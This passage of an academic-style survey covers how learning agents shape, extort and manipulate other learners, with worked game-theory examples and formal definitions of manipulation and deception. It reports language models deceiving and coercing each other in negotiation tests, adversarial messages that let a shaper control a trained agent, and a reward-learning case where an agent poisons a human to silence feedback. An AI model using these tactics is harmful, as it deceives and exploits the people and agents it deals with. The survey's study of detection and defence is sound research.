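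People can give in to extortion even when they know that their opponent is a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer strategies. The extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one when the game was long enough and the players knew that they were facing a computer. Once they had learned how the game went, people cooperated with the two strategies about equally often. Knowing that an opponent is a computer isn't the same as knowing its strategy, but the result suggests that extortion can work even when the target doesn't think it is dealing with a friendly person.

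The more important distinction therefore seems to be between strategies that stay fixed and strategies that change. Tit-for-tat and committed extortion give the target stable consequences and let it choose. The M-FOS shaper that faced a naive learner changed the consequences once the learner had adapted to them. The language-model shaper in the prisoner's dilemma also reduced its cooperation in stages, and it earned 3.97, more than any extortion strategy could earn from a target that responds well.

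### When both sides shape

Shaping can still be objectionable when both agents do it, because an agent can shape another without knowing that the other is doing the same. *COLA* (2022) explains that two LOLA agents each assume that the other is naive, behaviour that earlier work had called "arrogant". Each tries to steer the other without allowing for being steered itself. M-FOS, LOLA and COALA-PG agents achieve high cooperative scores with their own kind, but these scores don't show that each agent knows the other is shaping it.

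An agent that tries to shape its opponent's learning can do badly if it doesn't know that the opponent is doing the same. In the version of chicken used by Lu and colleagues, a player who goes straight against one who swerves wins 1, and both lose 100 if they crash. A LOLA agent learns to go straight in order to make its opponent swerve, which works against most learners. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96 each.

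An agent can also exploit another shaper. When trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful policies, M-FOS averaged −0.73 against LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA averaged −2.09. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS by reinforcement learning instead, both agents averaged about −1. LOLA modeled its opponent as a learner, but modeled it incorrectly. LOLA's being a shaper too doesn't make what M-FOS did any less exploitative.

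Shaping is much easier to defend as fair when each agent has a roughly correct model of how the other shapes and can respond to it. Neither then relies on the other assuming that its policy is fixed. They may still bargain hard, and one may have more to offer, but each can refuse terms that are worse than mutual defection. If the agents act for people, those people must also have accepted this kind of contest, as a firm does when it enters its program in a trading competition.

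Cooperation between shapers may still depend on exploiting other agents. In experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, shapers learned to cooperate with one another only when the training group included naive learners, which they continued to extort. This harms no one in a simulation, but if companies trained such agents in a live market, the shapers would practise on the businesses with the simplest learning programs.

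## Gains that depend on flaws in the other agent's learning

A shaper may earn a lot from a learner because the game favours it, or because the learner learns badly. To separate the two, one can calculate what the shaper would have earned from a fully rational opponent and attribute only the excess to the learner's faults. Game theorists call this benchmark the Stackelberg value or commitment value. It is the most the shaper can get by announcing a strategy and keeping to it while the opponent plays a best reply:

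$$V = \max_{\alpha}\; \max_{b \,\in\, \mathrm{BR}(\alpha)} u_S(\alpha, b)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the shaper's strategy, which may be random, $\mathrm{BR}(\alpha)$ is the set of the opponent's best replies to it, and $u_S$ is the shaper's average payoff. The opponent breaks ties in the shaper's favour, as the judge did for the prosecutor. The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate is a commitment value.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) note that the benchmark, the commitment value $V$, is at least as high as the shaper's payoff in any equilibrium of the game. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender who can't commit gets at most what a committed one would, so a shaper doesn't gain by not committing against a rational opponent. A shaper that earns more than $V$ must therefore be facing a target that makes mistakes or lacks information, like the judge who didn't know about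 the prosecutor's other tests. But in a long game, a target that sees the results of its choices has time to find out what it is facing, so if the shaper keeps earning more than $V$, the excess must come from the way the target learns.

### Regret and swap regret

Much of the theory concerns learners that meet a standard called no regret. Let $a^t$ and $b^t$ be the actions of the shaper and the target in round $t$, and let $u_T$ be the target's payoff. The target's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, with the shaper's actions held fixed:

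$$\mathrm{Reg} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_T(a^t, b) - u_T(a^t, b^t)\big]$$

A learner is no-regret if its expected regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whatever the shaper does.

Swap regret allows a finer comparison. It lets the target choose, in hindsight, a separate replacement $\varphi(b)$ for each action $b$:

$$\mathrm{SwapReg} = \max_{\varphi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_T(a^t, \varphi(b^t)) - u_T(a^t, b^t)\big]$$

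A driver might find that no single route would have beaten her actual choices over the year, but that the back road would have been faster on the days she took the motorway. She has swap regret even though she has no regret. Low swap regret implies low regret, because replacing every action with the same one is a special case of swapping.

### Exploiting a no-regret learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a shaper can get from learners of each kind. They used a game like the following, in which the shaper picks the row and its payoff comes first:

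| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper would like to play Bottom while the target plays Right. But a rational target that expects Bottom more than half the time plays Mid, and the shaper loses 2. If the shaper plays Bottom half the time or less, the target may play Right, but the shaper then averages at most 0. The target's other reply, Left, always gives the shaper 0, so the commitment value is 0.

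Now suppose the target plays whichever column would have earned the most so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The shaper plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500.

1. During the first half, Left builds up a total of 50, Right stays at 0, and Mid falls to −500. The target plays Left and the shaper earns nothing.
2. When the shaper switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 a round. It takes 50 rounds to use up its lead, and the target keeps playing it until then.
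3. The target then moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply and gains 1 a round, but it started from −500 and doesn't catch up until the last round. The shaper earns 2 in each of these 450 rounds.

The shaper averages 0.9 per round in a game where a rational opponent would have limited it to 0. The target earns 50 and then loses it, ending with 0. Playing Mid or Right in every round would also have earned 0, so the target has no regret. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 1 more in each round where it played Right if it had played Mid instead.

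Deng and colleagues prove that much the same plan works against any mean-based learner, one that rarely picks an action whose total past payoff is clearly below the best. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which makes actions with higher past payoffs more likely. Such a learner's next move depends only on one running total per action, so the shaper can plan how to change those totals over time. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best such plan.

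Employers can use a similar plan on a mean-based worker. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) discusses "free-fall" contracts, in which the employer pays for a while and then stops. The employer then benefits from any effort the worker still makes because that effort paid best in total over past rounds. These contracts are not always best for the employer, who in one example earned at most 0.753 a round from the best free-fall contract and at least 0.764 from one that kept paying.

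Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that the target's rule of picking the action with the best record is optimal if payoffs in every round come from the same distribution. The rule fails because the shaper changes its behaviour and the target still counts the old rounds.

### What low swap regret protects against

A learner with low swap regret would defeat the plan. As Hartline explains, such a learner keeps a separate record for each action, covering the rounds in which it played that action. When it first moves to Right, its record for Right is empty. The shaper is playing Bottom, so the record soon shows that Mid would have been better. The learner then moves to Mid, and the shaper loses 2 a round for most of the second half.

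Deng and colleagues prove that no plan can beat the commitment value against such a learner by more than an amount per round that vanishes over time. We can see why by grouping the rounds by what the target played. In the rounds where it played Right, the shaper used some mixture of Top and Bottom. If the target has no swap regret, Right was a best reply to that mixture, so the shaper's average payoff in those rounds can't exceed what it would have got by announcing the mixture openly. The same is true of Left and Mid. The order of the shaper's moves makes no difference.

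They also show that a shaper can get very close to $V$ from any no-regret learner by repeating one strategy, as long as none of the target's actions is redundant. Low swap regret therefore removes the shaper's gains above $V$, but the shaper keeps the advantage it gets from the game.

Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection in two kinds of game. If the target has only two actions, having no regret implies having no swap regret. In zero-sum games, a shaper can't beat $V$ against any no-regret learner. Matching pennies is zero-sum and its $V$ is 0, yet the language-model shaper won 0.98 a round against a naive learner. Either always showing heads or always showing tails would have at least broken even against the same moves, so a target that kept losing at that rate would build up regret of at least 0.98 a round, far short of even the no-regret standard.

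The protection can take a long time to arrive. Hartline writes the limit on the shaper's average payoff as $V + Cr$, where $r$ is the target's swap regret per round and $C$ depends on the game. He gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, $\epsilon$ |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The commitment value is 0, because the target prefers Right whenever the shaper might play Up. But the target loses only $\epsilon$ by playing Left against Up, and this small mistake can give the shaper a large gain. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a target whose swap regret is 0.005 a round could be playing Left while the shaper plays Up half the time, which gives the shaper 0.5 a round.

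Low swap regret also takes longer to achieve than low ordinary regret. For standard methods with $n$ actions, Lin and Chen quote guarantees that are weaker for swap regret by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 actions, a learner would need about 100 times as many rounds for an equally strong guarantee, so a designer who doesn't expect the learner to face a shaper could reasonably choose a simpler method that guarantees only low ordinary regret.

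In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner also has to stop cooperating almost entirely. Regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed, and with the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, defecting then always earns 1 more than cooperating. Each round of cooperation therefore adds 1 to the learner's regret. An extortioner can't profit from such a learner, but a tit-for-tat player can't teach it to cooperate either, so it and the tit-for-tat player both end up with −2 a round instead of −1. Whether this is a drawback depends on who else is affected. Hartline describes regulators who might require pricing programs to have low regret so that sellers don't learn to keep prices high together.

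### Persuading a receiver that learns

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, extended these results to persuasion. Their receiver doesn't know how the sender chooses its signals and has to learn from experience how to respond to each one. The sender commits to nothing. Let $U^*$ be the most a sender could get from a rational receiver that knew its method, and let $r$ be the receiver's regret per round, counted separately for each signal. By using one fixed method, the sender can secure an average of at least

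$$U^* - 4B\sqrt{\Big(1 + \frac{2}{p_0}\Big)\frac{r}{G}}$$

and if $r_s$ is the receiver's swap regret per round, no method gives the sender more than

$$U^* + 2B\Big(1 + \frac{2}{p_0}\Big)\frac{r_s}{G}$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute value of the sender's payoff and $p_0$ is the prior probability of the least likely state. $G$ is a margin such that, for every action, there is some belief at which that action beats all the others by at least $G$. Both bounds hold once regret is small enough.

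For the prosecutor, $B = 1$, $p_0 = 0.3$ and $G = 1$. If the judge's swap regret is 0.001 per case, he can guarantee convictions in at least 25% of cases and can't get them in more than 61.5%. The true range is narrower. He can't get more than 60.1%, and a further result of Lin and Chen shows that no strategy guarantees him more than about 57%. The judge's small errors can therefore lower his conviction rate much more than they can raise it. His best test leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a "guilty" reading, so she could acquit everyone without any regret.

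The sender does not have this problem with a mean-based receiver. In a simplified version of Lin and Chen's example, the state is A or B with equal probability, and the receiver's payoffs are the same as the target's in the game above, with A in place of Top and B in place of Bottom. The sender earns 2 if the receiver plays Right in state B, loses 2 if the receiver plays Right in state A, and earns nothing otherwise. The sender could earn no more than 0 against a rational receiver.

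For the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, the sender sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B. Then it reverses the code. Signal 1 now means B, but the receiver's record for signal 1 still contains so many A rounds that Mid looks bad. After 25 rounds with signal 1 under the new code, the receiver therefore plays Right in the remaining 225. The sender earns 450 in total, or 0.45 a round.

Anyone who knows the current code in this scheme can identify the state with certainty from each signal. A receiver that noticed the reversal immediately would earn 0.55 a round. The mean-based receiver earns 0, the same as if it had ignored the signals and always played Right. The change of code misled the receiver, even though no single signal is a lie.

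### Where the limits stop holding

The limit on the sender holds when only the sender has private information. Lin and Chen note that if the target also has private information, such as how much it values an item in an auction, a shaper can sometimes do much better than $U^*$ even against a learner with no swap regret. Researchers have since found a stronger standard, profile swap regret, that prevents this.

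In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) call learners non-manipulable if the shaper can always do as well by repeating one fixed strategy, possibly a randomized one, as by changing its strategy over time. A single no-regret learner is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret, but they found that this equivalence fails when two learners face one shaper.

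In the example, the shaper and both learners each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the shaper, and the shaper earns 1 if the learners differ. Both learners run the same algorithm, which guarantees no swap regret, so both have the same probability $p$ of choosing 1. They differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of $1/2$ when $p = 1/2$. A shaper that alternates between 0 and 1 keeps $p$ almost exactly at $1/2$. If it flips a coin instead, runs of the same result pull $p$ away from $1/2$, and the shaper earns less. The proven difference is only about 0.00001 a round, but it persists however long the game runs, and the true difference may be larger.

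This manipulation is rather mild. The learners match the shaper about half the time whether it alternates or flips a fair coin, so they lose nothing. The shaper doesn't exceed its commitment value either. If it announced that it would flip a fair coin, rational learners would be indifferent between 0 and 1, and under the usual assumption about ties they would always differ from each other.

Collina and colleagues also built algorithms that remove the shaper's advantage without shared random numbers, which may be unavailable to competing sellers on a marketplace, for example. The algorithms have to compute an equilibrium among the learners in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient method exists unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

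A learner with no swap regret can also shape the player who is trying to shape it. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner that does this by acting as if it had different payoffs, while still meeting the no-swap-regret standard. It punishes the other player for strategies close to the one that would secure the commitment value, until that player gives them up.

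Some flaws reduce a shaper's gains. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) studies a sender that must learn, from the receiver's actions, how far the receiver departs from Bayes' rule. Suppose the prosecutor's judge moves only halfway from her starting belief to the one Bayes' rule gives. She then convicts only on evidence that would make a Bayesian judge at least 70% sure, and the prosecutor's best test produces 43 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60.

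### Messages that tell the target nothing

The learners above receive payoffs and signals that matter to them. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a shaper could influence a learner using only messages that don't matter. The target sees the full state of its environment, plus a few extra numbers from the shaper. These numbers depend only on the current state, so they tell the target nothing new, and they have no effect on its rewards or on what happens next. The shaper can't hide any of the state, see the target's actions or weights, or change its messages during the target's training. It improves them only between complete training runs, by trial and error over many new targets.

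Lu and colleagues prove that these messages have no effect on a target that keeps a separate table entry for each combination of state and message, if its starting policy doesn't depend on the message. Each state always comes with the same message, so changing the messages only relabels the states. They also prove that any learner guaranteed to reach the best policy will still reach it, though perhaps much more slowly.

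Most modern learners use neural networks, which have neither kind of protection. A network uses the same weights for every state, so learning about one state changes its output in others. If a training step corrects an error $\delta$ in the output $f(s_1)$, with step size $\eta$, the output for another state changes by about

$$\Delta f(s_2) \approx \eta\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta f(s_1)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(s_2)$$

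The product of the two gradients is zero in a table because they involve different entries. In a network, the product depends on how the network processes the two inputs, which include the messages. The shaper can therefore influence which updates carry over from one state to another.

The experiments used four standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum upright, moving a robot arm to a point, and playing a small version of the video game Breakout. When the shaper aimed to lower the target's reward during training, targets did far worse than those that received random messages or only zeros. When it aimed to raise the reward, they learned faster. To find the cause, Lu and colleagues compared training steps from different parts of an episode in the pole-balancing task. Steps from the early part interfered with those from the end when the messages were harmful, and the two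 reinforced each other when the messages were helpful.

Planning over the target's whole training run was important. An older method, which adjusted its messages while the target was learning, did less harm even though it had more freedom, including the ability to send random messages. The target eventually learned to ignore its messages.

In a final set of experiments, the shaper used messages during training to make the target's behaviour depend on them, then used different messages to control the target after its training ended. It could move the cart, pendulum or arm to a position it chose almost as well as an agent trained directly to do so, although it had never practised on that particular target. The messages sent during training made this possible. In the robot-arm task, when those messages were random, even a controller that practised on the trained target could not get full control.

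As a defence, Lu and colleagues suggest removing inputs that outsiders could control and checking whether trained agents are receiving inputs unlike those they trained on. Removing inputs is difficult when nobody knows which ones are useless, because the messages depend on the state and so look relevant.

Measured against commitment value, this is an extreme case. A rational target would ignore the messages, so the shaper could gain no more by sending them than by staying silent, and everything it gains by harming or controlling the target is excess. But the shaper exploits a property that is hard to separate from what makes networks useful. What a network learns in one state carries over to others, so it can act sensibly in states it has never encountered. A tabular learner is immune, but it would have to learn about every state separately.

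### Excess gains and harm

The shaper's payoff in excess of the commitment value measures how much it gains from the target's faults. The target's loss can be very different, and can be measured by comparing what the target earned with what it could have guaranteed itself. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the commitment value has to allow for the shaper announcing a strategy that responds to the target's moves. It is the highest payoff the shaper can get while leaving the target at least what it would get by always defecting. All figures are per round.

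| Case | Shaper earned | Commitment value | Target earned | Target could guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-then-Bottom plan | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language models, matching pennies | 0.98 | 0 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Language models, prisoner's dilemma | 3.97 | 3.67 | 0.04 | 1 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner, prisoner's dilemma | −0.51 | −0.50 | −2.14 | −2 |

In the first case, the shaper has a large excess, but the target still gets as much as it could have guaranteed itself. In the last, M-FOS has no excess, yet the naive learner ends up worse off than if it had always defected. M-FOS exploited the learner's slow updates, but the yardstick doesn't capture this because M-FOS could have earned about the same from a rational opponent by openly bargaining hard.

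A defender of the yardstick could fairly answer that it identifies the source of a gain, and that harm needs a separate measurement like the one in the last two columns. But a regulator who checked only for excess gains would then clear M-FOS.

The yardstick also counts exploitation that helps the target. Suppose that in the first game the target earned an extra 2 whenever the shaper played Bottom, whatever column the target chose, and that the shaper earned 0.1 instead of 0 from Top and Left. The extra 2 doesn't affect which column is best, so the target behaves as before. Against a rational target, the shaper would play Top every time, and each would earn 0.1. With the plan of switching halfway, the shaper earns 0.95 a round and the target earns 1. The shaper is still exploiting the target's outdated totals, but a designer who fixed this fault would reduce the target's earnings by 90%.

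The helpful messages in the experiments by Lu and colleagues rely on a similar weakness, but they don't raise the shaper's payoff above its commitment value. A shaper that shares the target's aim always earns less than that value, however much it helps, because a rational target would have performed perfectly from the start. Detecting the shaper's influence requires comparing the target with an identical learner that receives no messages.

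A defender can accept that the plan in the modified game is exploitation, because the word describes how the shaper gains without implying that anyone has a valid complaint. The target's owner would still have a reason to want to know about it, because the target would make the same choices and earn nothing if the extra 2 disappeared.

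## Formal definitions of manipulation tested on the same cases

The commitment value measures how much a shaper gains from a target's faults. Other researchers have tried to define manipulation itself, or something close to it, precisely enough to test for it in a learning system. Their definitions often give different results for the same agent.

### One word, several meanings

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use the word "manipulation" differently. Sane and colleagues use "belief manipulation" for techniques that change observers' beliefs in hidden-role games, and mention deception as only one of the aims. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) use "manipulation" for strategic misreporting, in which an agent acts against its immediate interest so that a learner will misjudge its type. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo,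 Li and colleagues (2023) use it for several kinds of sabotage, including tampering with the rewards that robots send each other.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, define manipulation in a sense close to deception, as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions. They judge it by a model's output and make no claim about the model's intentions. They tested six language models in 13,590 scenarios. A model's rank for manipulation in one task barely predicted its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055 across the first five tasks.

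This may be partly because the measurements are so different. In a bargaining task, a model counted as manipulating if it overstated its valuation by more than 10%. In a common-pool task, the score was the share of its tokens that a model kept. Keeping tokens is selfish but needn't distort any information.

### Four axes

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and found that the definitions vary along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Their paper is about AI systems that influence people, and it doesn't combine the axes into a single definition.

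**Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. To check for this, Carroll and colleagues use a test from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. One draws a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some nodes are the agent's decisions or rewards. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for some decision $d$ and under every optimal policy,

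$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the agent's total reward, and $U_{X_d}$ is what that reward would be if $X$ took the value that $d$ would give it, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the reward.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so a path runs from the posts to the reward through the user's opinions. If the designers instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, that path disappears.

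For a shaper, the path runs from its moves through the target to its own return, and the shaping term is the gradient along this path. Without the path there is no incentive, but the presence of the path shows only that an incentive is possible, since the target might ignore the shaper. The diagram is also the same for the Avalon spy that hides its role and the teammate that reveals its own.

For the intent axis, Carroll and colleagues summarise a test from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to be better. Every optimal move passes this test, so passing it shows only that the action wasn't an accident.

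Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a more useful test for whether an agent intends to affect an outcome $O$ by taking action $a$. It asks whether the agent would still have a reason to prefer $a$ if it could have the same outcome anyway:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a',\; O \text{ as it would be under } a]$$

$\mathrm{REF}(a)$ is a chosen set of alternative actions and $u$ is the agent's utility. If the agent was aiming for several outcomes at once, one fixes them all together, and the set of fixed outcomes must contain only those that are needed.

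The spy with the objective $J = p - 4b$ passes this test. If it casts the telltale vote 20% of the time, suspicion after a vote is 0.5 and $J = -1.8$. At 60%, suspicion is 0.75 and $J = -2.4$. But if suspicion stayed at 0.5, voting 60% of the time would give $-1.4$. The spy votes less often only because of what others would think, so it intends to affect their suspicion. The teammate with $J = p + 4b$ gets 3.6 by voting 60% of the time, and would get only 3.2 by voting 20% of the time even if others recognised it to the same degree. Compared with voting 20% of the time, then, revealing its role is a side effect of voting at a rate it would prefer anyway.

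Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome depends on how one chooses the model's variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a man whose body will stop it. Whoever diverts the trolley intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but intends his death if a single variable covers both. Similarly, a spy intends others to trust it, but it doesn't intend their trust to be mistaken if a separate variable records whether the trust is mistaken.

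**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. They admit it is unclear whether the person has to know how the system decides, how it was trained, or simply that it is running.

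**Harm.** Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. It is hard to decide what would have happened instead. A person's earlier state is not an adequate baseline, because people change anyway, often for the better.

Carroll and colleagues think an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on the incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. But a definition without intent would be too broad, since it would include a system that did something covert and harmful once while trying random actions.

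### Deception in causal games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception for causal diagrams with several agents. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe it.

The definition of belief refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false.

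In their war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, and another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. This gives the signaller 2.9 on average, whereas honestly retreating when weak would give it 2.8.

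A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. It intends the target to hold off, since it would retreat if that were safe. The target acts as though it had seen that the signaller was strong, which the signaller knows is false.

But a target that knows the signaller's policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to the signaller being strong, which is correct. By the standard of a well-informed Bayesian observer, the signaller has hidden its type without misleading anyone. The causal definition treats 90% confidence as belief if it leads to the same action as certainty would, so it counts a well-calibrated target as deceived one time in ten, when the signaller is weak.

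Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of preventing deception. One removes the path from the signaller's decision to the target's decision during training, so the signaller can't learn to exploit it. This made the signaller honest in the war game. In their other game, the signaller can earn only by telling the target which of three numbers to bet on, and it sometimes gains from naming the wrong one. Without the path, the signaller had nothing to learn from, so it didn't learn to inform the target either.

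The other method, called shielding, checks each improved policy for deception and rejects any that fail. It found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs an honest policy to start from, and it checks every possible state of the game, which is practical only for very small games.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, classify influence by how it changes the target's decision:

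- In persuasion, an agent provides information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, so that the target comes to prefer the requested action.
- In deception, it changes the target's factual premises by introducing false information.
- In coercion, it threatens and imposes costs, and the target acts to avoid or reduce them.

This notion of persuasion is broader than rational persuasion, because a framing can change a decision without giving the target a reason.

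They tested persuasion, coercion and deception by having two language models, each representing a user, negotiate a meeting time. When they told one model to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. Telling it to persuade raised this to 36.3%, but 34.9% of runs ended without a deal. With coercion, it got its slot in 53.5% of runs and no deal in 44.7%, though these negotiations had a lower limit on turns, which may have added to the failures. Deception worked best for the model, which got its slot in 69.7% of runs and no deal in only 13.4%.

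Negotiations over persuasion usually failed because the target, most often Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise that the influencer rejected. A target that can see it is under pressure can hold out for something better, but it has no reason to if it believes a lie. This result gives some support to treating deception separately from open pressure, although the two also differ in other ways.

### Influence as a change in action probabilities

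Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured influence without any reference to truth, harm or intent. They gave agent $k$ a bonus for its effect on each other agent $j$:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\big]$$

Here $s^j$ is what agent $j$ sees. The first distribution is over $j$'s next action, given the action $k$ took. The second averages over the other actions $k$ might have taken.

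The bonus made groups more cooperative in two games about harvesting apples. In one, an agent with the bonus learned to stand still unless it was going for an apple. When it moved, another agent could infer there was an apple outside its own field of view.

But the formula doesn't distinguish informing from misleading. Suppose a listener hears two signals equally often, and goes left 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. The speaker's influence is about 0.37 whether the signals lead the listener to the apples or away from them.

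The bonus can be higher for worse information, as the prosecutor's test shows. The judge always convicts after a "guilty" reading and always acquits after an "innocent" one. She convicts 30% of defendants with the perfect test and 60% with the prosecutor's test, and the average influence rises from 0.61 to 0.67. An agent that maximized only influence would choose a false positive rate of 2/7, at which the judge convicts exactly half of defendants and the average influence reaches its maximum of 0.69.

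Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent's actions could influence another agent uncooperatively, but argue that messages don't have this problem because the listener can ignore them. Since the listener learns only from the game's rewards, it should respond to a message only if the information helps it.

That expectation is reasonable when the listener has finished learning and the speaker's behavior is stable. It doesn't hold for the mean-based receiver whose sender reversed its code halfway through, or for the networks that Lu and colleagues harmed with messages containing no new information. Even when the argument holds, it shows only that listening is better than not listening, which is also true for the judge who breaks even.

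### Manipulating what another agent learns to want

The targets so far have had fixed goals. In reward learning, an AI agent doesn't know its goal at first and infers it from what a person says or does. Ward (2022) points out in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* that another agent may then gain by interfering with that person.

Ward's example has two pairs, each with a person and an AI agent that makes vaccines for them. There are two types of vaccine, and the people may want them in different proportions. One agent can poison the person in the other pair, who then gives no feedback, so the rival agent never learns what to make.

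Ward says an agent has an influence incentive over a variable if the variable would have been different had the agent not played optimally. This definition covers side effects, which the test by Everitt and colleagues leaves out. An influence incentive over a target's action is a manipulation incentive if the influence leaves the target worse off, and a cooperation incentive if it leaves the target better off.

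The definition doesn't restrict how the influence works, so poisoning someone meets it, although poisoning is assault and few people would call it manipulation. A player who wins a zero-sum game by forcing the opponent into bad moves also meets the definition.

As a remedy, Ward proposes a shared value prior, an assumption built into each agent that all people want similar things. The agent can then learn about its own human's wishes from the other pair's human. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for making the right type of vaccine, doesn't yet know which type is right, and could gain 3 by silencing the other human. If it assumes the two humans' wishes are unrelated, listening gains it nothing, so it silences the other human. If it thinks they agree with probability 0.9, listening raises its chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.9. That adds 4 to its expected reward, more than the 3 from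 silencing, so it lets the other human speak. In this example, the agent does so only if it puts the probability of agreement above 0.8.

Rohin Shah objected in a comment that this is at best temporary, because once the agent has learned all it can about its own goal, listening is again worth nothing and silencing the person is still worth 3. He was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward agreed that both were problems and wasn't sure about endorsing the prior, but thought changing the training environment was the right kind of solution. Ward also noted that an agent might interrogate the other human for as much information as possible.

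Manipulation of this sort can harm people who aren't its targets. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make targets behave however the manipulator likes, and is indifferent to which targets behave in which way, then an observer can learn nothing from a target's behaviour about what the target wants. An observer who merely can't tell whether someone is manipulating the target has much the same problem.

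### Paying other learners

An agent can also influence a learner openly, by adding to its reward. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents do this in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. In the smallest version of their Escape Room game, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point of reward, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Neither would pull the lever without an incentive. If the agent at the door gives the other 2 points for pulling it, the agent at the lever ends up with 1 point and the agent at the door with 8.

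Ordinary reinforcement learning agents rarely learn to influence others through payments, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only many updates after the episode in which the payer made it. In LIO, a method from Yang and colleagues, the payer waits for the recipient to learn from the payments, then adjusts them according to the change in its own return from the game, minus a charge for what it paid.

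LIO uses the same chain rule as LOLA, but a LOLA agent has to change how it plays to shape the target, while a LIO agent can keep playing the same way and change the reward it transfers to the target. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so any transfer between 1 and 2 for cooperating leaves both better off. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation.

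Nikkhoo and colleagues attacked this system with fake payments. A hostile robot sends the others the same reward whatever they do, and this reward is far larger than any in the game. The group's task completion rate fell sharply. They argue that the constant swamps the real rewards, so the recipients' gradients vanish and the robots stop learning. In a game of fixed length, however, adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes estimates of it extremely noisy. In Escape Room, the payments probably also give robots a reason not to open the door, because opening it ends the episode and they are paid in every round.

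If the payments were money that the robot's owner could keep, staying in the room would be sensible. They are fake because the number in the robot's reward no longer represents anything its owner wants. Telling a real incentive from a fake one therefore requires knowing both the recipient's reward and what that reward is supposed to measure.

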